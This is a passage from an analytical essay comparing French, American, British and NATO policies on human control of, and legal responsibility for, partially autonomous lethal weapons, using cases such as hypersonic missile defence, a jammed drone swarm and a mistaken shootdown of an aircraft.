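JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on AI, doesn't settle how much human control the UK requires. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, gives the directive's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and quotes the wider British framework as seeking "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners for a treaty popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", and many of them mean that a person should judge each attack. Under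 the British formula, the involvement needed to achieve meaningful control depends on the context, so a commander who sets good parameters and then takes no further part could in principle satisfy it. Tan considers the British phrase as ambiguous as the American one.

NATO's governability principle calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to take steps, such as deactivation, if a system behaves in unintended ways. Another NATO principle requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", almost exactly the wording Esper adopted. "Interaction" is a weak standard of control, since a sailor reading a radar screen is interacting with a machine, but the term lets all the allies sign up without changing their own rules.

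### A ship under missile attack

Suppose a warship faces hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or about 1.7 kilometres per second. If the ship detects one 30 kilometres away, the crew has less than 18 seconds to recognise it, decide what to do and shoot it down. If several arrived together, the crew could not realistically approve each shot. A sailor with a stop button could perhaps halt the firing, but would have little time to decide whether to.

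The Defence Ethics Committee would let a ship defend itself automatically. It cited hypersonic missiles as a reason for speeding up military decisions, and said PALWS offer a decisive advantage in ship self-protection. The captain would still have to set an employment framework. For example, the framework could allow the system to engage objects heading for the ship above a certain speed and within a certain range, until the ship leaves the danger zone. If the captain wanted the system to attack the aircraft that launched the missiles, the chain of command would have to validate a new framework.

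Under Directive 3000.09, the weapon wouldn't need senior review if an operator supervised it, because it would be defending a crewed ship against a sudden attack. The British policy uses a similar case to argue that real-time supervision can be an inappropriate constraint, since defences against hypersonic weapons may have to fire faster than a person can react. NATO's principles would also allow the weapon, provided the crew could switch it off if it behaved in unintended ways.

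The four texts agree here partly because this is an easy case. No airliner flies at five times the speed of sound, so a speed threshold set beforehand protects civilians rather well. If the threat were slow drones near a busy airport, the same automatic mode could endanger light aircraft. The captain would need much tighter limits, and would probably have enough time to approve each shot.

### A swarm that loses its link

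Suppose command sends 20 drones to destroy tanks in a ten-kilometre square of farmland within an hour, and the enemy jams the radio link after ten minutes. Nobody can then cancel the mission, correct a mistake or signal to the drones that a column of refugees has entered the square.

The French opinion reproduces definitions from the armed forces' joint doctrine centre that cover the loss of a communications link. If the link breaks by accident, a system that is "semi-autonomous" in the French centre's sense, which differs from the American one, must keep strictly to the last mission framework it received. That framework may include an instruction to return, or to wait once the mission is finished. Without such an instruction, drones sent to attack tanks could continue for the remaining 50 minutes of their mission. They could share out targets among themselves but couldn't accept a new kind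 of target, because no commander could validate the change. The committee also mentions self-destruction on loss of contact, but doesn't make it compulsory.

American officials would treat this swarm as an autonomous weapon system, and the exemption for defending ships wouldn't apply. After the link failed, the drones couldn't ask an operator for help, so they would have to break off if they couldn't stay within the commander's intentions. If they could stay within those intentions, the directive wouldn't automatically require them to stop. A former Pentagon official argues in War on the Rocks that jamming of remotely piloted systems makes AI-enabled weapons necessary. For a buyer who agrees, a swarm that always stopped when jammed would lose much of its value. The Senate committee's draft would make a swarm that continued without a link harder to justify, because it requires supervision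 and a means of intervention.

In the UK, the answer would depend on what kind of human involvement officials relied on when they approved the swarm. The drones should stop when the link fails if officials had counted on live supervision, but could continue if they had judged the area and time limits to be enough. NATO's principles don't specify which should happen. An automatic timer might meet the requirement that a system can be deactivated, but it couldn't respond to the refugees.

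Tan describes a harder version. A brigade launches a swarm at a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may look for them one by one. Tan thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgment, since the commander approved an attack on a formation. Under the French rules, whether the swarm may do so would depend on the employment framework. The French committee requires command to name a target but doesn't say how narrowly. Command could name "that formation" or "any tank in this square", and the second gives the machine far more to decide.

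### Do limits set beforehand amount to control?

A commander who sets limits on a weapon is predicting what it will encounter within them, and that prediction may be wrong half an hour later. Soldiers may surrender, an ambulance may arrive, or the tank crews may park beside a school. The legal test of proportionality depends on the civilian harm a commander expects, so such a change can make a lawful attack unlawful. A person supervising the weapon might notice the change, but the weapon itself can respond only to changes that its sensors can detect and its engineers have prepared it to handle.

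Defenders of the French approach can best reply that commanders can reduce how much they have to predict by choosing a smaller area, a shorter mission and a narrower target. Ten minutes over an empty desert leaves little room for surprises, but an hour over a town leaves so much that I would not call these limits control without a working link. A weaker reply is that commanders have always had to accept such uncertainty, since nobody can recall an artillery shell and some missiles fly for a long time after launch. But a gunner chooses where a shell is meant to land, whereas a PALWS may select where to strike after the commander has stopped watching.

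The other main objection is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The Defence Ethics Committee warned that automation can weaken soldiers' normal ways of detecting errors and let their attention wander. Soldiers may stop questioning the system's suggestions, refuse to take over, or lose confidence that they could cope if they did. The committee therefore said that designers must not treat people as a last resort for whatever the automated functions can't handle.

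This problem weakens the other two forms of control more. An operator who approves every target the software proposes adds very little, and a bored supervisor may miss an engagement that should be stopped. A commander who sets limits before a mission usually has more time to think and can ask a lawyer. People under pressure can also make serious mistakes without trusting machines too much. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

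Still, commanders who set limits can suffer from automation bias too. After 50 missions without an incident, a commander may allow a larger area, a longer mission and a looser description of the target, and each step will seem reasonable given the record. Every mission would still have an employment framework, as guideline 6 requires. The French committee's main protections against this are training, feedback from operations and repeated assessment of how automation alters human control. None of them sets a maximum area or mission length.

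## Who answers when a weapon does harm

Limits and supervision won't prevent every mistake. When a weapon kills the wrong people, an investigator has to find out why, and a court may have to decide whether anyone is guilty. Some philosophers argue that nobody may be to blame when the weapon is autonomous. The French, American, British and NATO texts all state that humans remain responsible, but that doesn't refute the philosophers' argument.

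### The responsibility gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons three years later. Suppose command sends a drone to destroy tanks in a square of farmland, and it destroys a combine harvester and kills the farmer. The argument has three premises:

- The drone's software, not a person, selected the harvester.
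- No human intended the farmer's death or foresaw it.
- It is unfair to blame people for harm that they neither intended nor foresaw.

If all three are true, it is unfair to blame any human for the death. Blaming the drone would be pointless because it can't understand a trial or suffer punishment. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it.

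The premise about blame is the weakest. Most people would blame a driver who kills a pedestrian while reading a text message, even though the driver neither wanted nor expected it. It is enough that the driver should have foreseen the danger. A defender of the argument can accept this and reply that some failures are so strange that no reasonable person would have foreseen them. Such failures are much rarer than ordinary carelessness, but machine learning makes them more likely because engineers can't always tell what a system has learned.

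Responsibility is also hard to assign in practice, because dozens of people may have labelled the drone's training images, written its software, tested it, approved it and planned the mission. Each may have made a mistake too small to make them guilty of a death. Good records can help an investigator work out who did what, but they don't change whether anyone could have foreseen the accident.

### France: the people behind the thing

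The Defence Ethics Committee denies that a weapon makes choices in the sense that matters for blame. It considers a PALWS "a thing", so only the people behind it can be responsible. This is correct, but it doesn't defeat the argument, because one can replace the premise about choice with the premise that the software produced a result nobody predicted. Whether blame is fair then depends on what people should have known.

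The committee reprints the relevant criminal law. The Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. A person must mean to cause a result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who sends a drone into a crowded market, knowing that it can't tell fighters from shoppers, could meet that test. An officer who knows only that the drone makes occasional mistakes probably wouldn't.

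Command responsibility doesn't easily solve this problem. Under Article 28 of the statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes that forces under their control commit, if they should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures against them. The committee regards weapons as things, and a thing can't commit a crime, so this rule is hard to apply to them. A commander could answer under Article 28 for soldiers who deliberately misuse a PALWS, but not for a PALWS that mistakes a harvester for a tank.

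The French Penal Code reaches further, since under Article 121-3 recklessness and negligence can be crimes where the law so provides. Judges consider the person's role, powers and means. Individuals who contributed only indirectly to the damage are guilty only if they deliberately broke a specific legal duty of care, or committed serious misconduct that exposed someone to a grave risk they must have known about. An engineer who hid a known fault could be guilty, while one who carelessly missed it probably wouldn't be. This higher threshold doesn't apply to companies. Article 121-2 allows manufacturers to be prosecuted but exempts the French state.

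Soldiers have further defences. A sailor who switches on a weapon under orders from a lawful authority is not criminally liable unless the order was manifestly unlawful. French law also gives soldiers a special immunity for killing enemies in combat, though the committee stresses that this immunity does not cover war crimes. Negligence law may therefore offer less recourse when French forces kill people by mistake abroad than Article 121-3 suggests.

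The Defence Ethics Committee's practical answer is to settle roles in advance. AI for Humanity, an earlier French report on AI policy, had called for a predetermined procedure for attributing responsibility to a human being. In Guideline 11 of its 2021 opinion, the committee applies much the same idea to weapons by calling for a formal chain of responsibility that covers the definition, design, development, qualification and use of a PALWS. It describes the result as a map of the people involved and their responsibilities. Much of the material for this map already exists, since procurement rules define who does what during development, doctrine defines how a weapon fits into the chain of command, and each operation order sets out who is responsible for opening fire.

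The map is mainly useful when many people are involved, because an investigator can use it to see whom to question about each decision. It doesn't establish who is guilty, and the committee wants the ministry to prepare it without trying to predict what a court would decide.

The ministry qualifies a weapon by checking that it meets its requirements. Under Guideline 18, this process should make it possible to investigate after an incident. Commanders may change a weapon's mission, but changing its field of employment, the uses for which it has been qualified, requires a regulated technical and operational process. An investigator could therefore compare what a crew did with what engineers had tested. If a gun qualified for the open sea shot down an aircraft over a harbour, investigators would first question the people who moved it there.

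Guideline 10 of the committee's 2025 opinion for the French Ministry of the Armed Forces extends the list of people with defined responsibilities to manufacturers, programmers and the annotators who label training data. Annotators matter because software trained on pictures of ferries labelled as patrol boats may later attack a ferry. But an annotator may label thousands of images, and it would be hard to show that any one label caused a death. The longer list gives investigators more people to examine, but it also makes it easier for each of them to blame someone else.

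To help with this, the same opinion asks that designers, users and the authorities in between receive a document describing the system's purpose, methods, and training and test data, who was responsible for what, and the likely consequences of using it. A commander who received such a document and ignored a warning in it couldn't easily claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

*Cadre juridique, éthique et normatif*, a report from the École de guerre économique, recommends refusing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), partly because they escape legal categories built around an identifiable human decision-maker. This reasoning implies that the responsibility gap is real for LAWS. The French position is easier to defend if one accepts this, because France refuses the weapons for which the gap would be widest and tries to narrow it for the rest.

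### The United States: informed commanders and good records

The Defense Innovation Board calls AI systems "tools" without legal or moral agency, and describes three layers of human responsibility. The people who design, buy, test and provide training for a system answer for that work. Commanders and operators answer for how they use it during hostilities. After the fighting, the Department of Defense can hold its personnel accountable under the law of war and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces.

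The board takes the problem of foresight more seriously than the French committee. It argues that commanders and operators can be responsible only if they have relevant training, know the situation around them, and have enough information about how the system behaves. It compares this to consent, which must be voluntary, intentional and informed. The board largely accepts that blame depends on what a person knew, and tries to make sure that commanders know enough.

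This standard is fair, but it gives a captain a good excuse if the department supplies a poorly explained weapon. Responsibility should then move to whoever approved the training or left out the warning. The board recognised that people often have overlapping authority over a system, and that responsibility tends to be traced only after something has gone wrong. It wanted contractors, programme managers and department leaders to settle who is responsible from the start.

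The board also wanted human beings to remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. CNAS (2019), a think tank in Washington, singled out "outcomes" as the most important of these. The wording the department adopted, which appears in the U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*, omits "outcomes" and replaces "human beings" with "DOD personnel".

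Both changes narrow who is responsible and for what. A gunner can take responsibility for using a weapon correctly without taking responsibility for the aircraft it hit. Making members of the department responsible, rather than human beings in general, usually leaves out a contractor's programmer. The law of war still applies, so the changes don't give anyone immunity, but the adopted principle covers fewer people than guideline 10 of the French opinion of 2025.

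Government indemnification may also protect contractors. The Defense Innovation Board noted that the US government covers some defence suppliers' liability when their products harm third parties. The board thought this might encourage some contractors to take more risks. It suggested that the Department of Defense consider the effect on AI development, but didn't call for an end to the practice.

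Under the "traceable" principle, which is meant to supply the evidence, technical experts should understand how a system is developed and operates, and be able to audit its methods, data sources and design documents. For development, the board recommended documenting how a dataset was collected, what its creators assumed and what uses they intended. For systems in service, it suggested logging who used a system and for what purpose, holding a review after each deployment, and automatically testing learning systems on hypothetical cases to see whether their behaviour has changed.

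These records would help most on a large ship with plenty of storage. The board admitted that small systems at the front have tight limits on weight and power, and that engineers may have to trade record-keeping against other functions. Loitering munitions are even harder to investigate because they destroy themselves along with the target. Unless the munition transmitted its data before impact, investigators may never learn why it selected that target.

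The board also relied on state responsibility, the rule that a state is responsible for internationally wrongful acts by its organs. If American forces break international law with an AI system, the United States owes the injured state a remedy even if no individual is guilty. This is a good answer to who owes the remedy, but it doesn't satisfy someone who wants a person held accountable for a death.

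### The UK: a duty to refuse

Of the four, only the UK uses the term "responsibility gap". The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) lists it among the main challenges of military AI, describing it as a possible gap between systems that make decisions and the commanders responsible for them. The ministry answers that humans, as "unique moral agents", must always be responsible for the ethical use of AI, but on its own this only restates the conclusion it is meant to support.

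The policy's rule for duty holders is a better answer. In British defence, duty holders are the people in charge of activities that could put lives at risk. The UK Ministry of Defence forbids deploying or using an AI system without clear lines of responsibility and accountability. Duty holders should not accept those responsibilities unless they are satisfied that they can exercise "control commensurate with the various risks".

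This rule places the blame on the earlier decision to accept the drone. Duty holders must judge whether they can control it well enough, and if they accept one that they can't control, they have already done something wrong before it hurts anyone. They can fairly answer for that decision even if they didn't foresee that the drone would attack a particular harvester.

The weakness is that duty holders only have to satisfy themselves. An officer under pressure to get a weapon into service may be easily satisfied, and refusing could harm their career. The policy does require the ministry to be able to audit a system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people formally responsible for it. This gives duty holders grounds to ask for an audit, but it does not protect them from a superior who wants a quick answer.

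Under the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), each major defence organisation has a responsible AI senior officer. The ministry says this officer ensures that the organisation has the processes, policies and means of escalation to show it has addressed each ethical principle. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the officers as accountable for putting AI ethics and compliance into practice. It adds that the ministry doesn't expect suppliers to appoint such an officer, though many suppliers have similar roles.

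If a British weapon killed the wrong people, the commander would have to explain the mission, the duty holder would have to explain why the risk had seemed acceptable, and a senior officer of this kind would have to say whether the organisation had followed its own process. The senior officer would not normally answer for a particular shot. This division makes it harder to blame everything on the operator, but it could also let a careless commander use the completed paperwork as a defence.

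The officers' first public report is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Its main finding, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*, is that every major organisation in the ministry has now appointed such an officer. The ministry describes this work as the start of a journey. The appointments are progress because they give people someone to escalate concerns to, but they aren't evidence that any officer has stopped a dangerous project. Outsiders also have trouble checking how the officers judge risk because the second part of JSP 936, an ethical risk assessment toolkit, is not public, according to the *Supporting Resources* page of a military ethics website.

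### NATO: a principle and a review board

The allies agreed in NATO's principles that "clear human responsibility shall apply". They didn't say which human would be responsible, or which premise of the gap argument they thought was false. Each government has to decide who is responsible under its own law, and French, British and American law would not always give the same answer. For example, France and the UK belong to the International Criminal Court, but the United States does not.

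NATO set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. The board brings national representatives together to exchange experience, and its first main task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. A good standard could help investigators by leading companies in many countries to keep similar records. But the board can't decide whether an officer was at fault, because it is not a court or an accident investigator.

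This matters most in joint operations. A French ship might serve under an Italian admiral and carry an American gun that uses targeting data from a British aircraft. If the gun hit the wrong target, four governments would each hold part of the evidence, and some of it would be secret. NATO's principle gives the allies a reason to agree beforehand who would answer for what, but it gives them no procedure for doing so.

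### An aircraft shot down by mistake

The Defence Ethics Committee asked who would be responsible if a Phalanx or a similar automatic gun destroyed a non-hostile aircraft (paragraphs 89 to 92). It thought responsibility would be harder to establish in that case than for a weapon that needs a prior human decision to fire.

Suppose a warship's captain expects a missile attack and switches such a gun to automatic. A small passenger plane descends towards the ship, the software classifies it as a missile, and the gun shoots it down. The table shows how an inquiry might proceed under each text.

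| Text | Who has to answer | On what record | Before whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| French opinions | Command, the crew, and those who designed, qualified and built the gun | Employment framework, operation order, qualification file, map of responsibilities | Command and military investigators, then perhaps a criminal court |
| US principles | Captain and operators, plus the officials who developed and tested the gun | Logs, design documents, after-action reviews | Superiors or a court-martial; another state may bring a claim against the US |
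| UK policy | Captain, duty holder and possibly the supplier | Statements of human control and of who owns each risk, audits | Accident investigators, and separately the courts |
| NATO principles | Humans whom the ship's government must identify | Whatever national rules require | The ship's own national authorities |

The French committee would ask who decided to use the gun there, whether they knew it could make such an error, whether the deployment followed doctrine, and whether the designers had documented the risk. These questions all concern human decisions made before the gun fired, so an investigator can pursue them even if nobody can explain the software's final calculation.

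The UK separates finding the causes of an accident from punishing those responsible. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Accident Investigation Branch conducts "no-blame" safety investigations, including into accidents that involve AI, to identify every factor that contributed. Witnesses will probably speak more openly if they don't expect the investigators to punish them, which makes it easier to prevent future accidents. But the families of the dead may also want to know whether somebody was at fault, and for that they need the police and the courts.

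In many versions of the case, there is no responsibility gap. If the captain left the gun on automatic for hours after the threat had passed, close to a busy air route, the captain was careless. If the manufacturer knew from tests that the software confused small planes with missiles and kept quiet, the manufacturer is the obvious one to blame. If the manufacturer warned the ministry and an official left the warning out of the manual, the official is at fault. A good record matters because without one the captain might be blamed for all three mistakes.

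Responsibility is hard to assign when everybody did their job: the tests were thorough, the captain had good reason to expect an attack, and the crew watched the screen, but the software failed in a way no engineer had seen before. The Defence Ethics Committee says that human responsibility is required "in all circumstances", but a French court would probably convict nobody. In such a case the declaration identifies people who must explain themselves, but it would be unjust to find one of them guilty, and the sailor nearest the switch would be the easiest to blame.

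A rare accident of this kind is arguably no worse than a hidden fault in an ordinary missile, which can also kill without making anyone a criminal. The comparison is less convincing if armies field thousands of weapons that they know will sometimes fail unpredictably. The ministers and commanders who accepted those failures could fairly answer for them, because they could expect the total even if each failure might be a surprise.

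The victims' families would still need compensation. State responsibility might provide it, but only if the shooting broke international law, and governments can argue that an honest and reasonable mistake does not break it. The American government never accepted legal liability after the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, but in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians who died.
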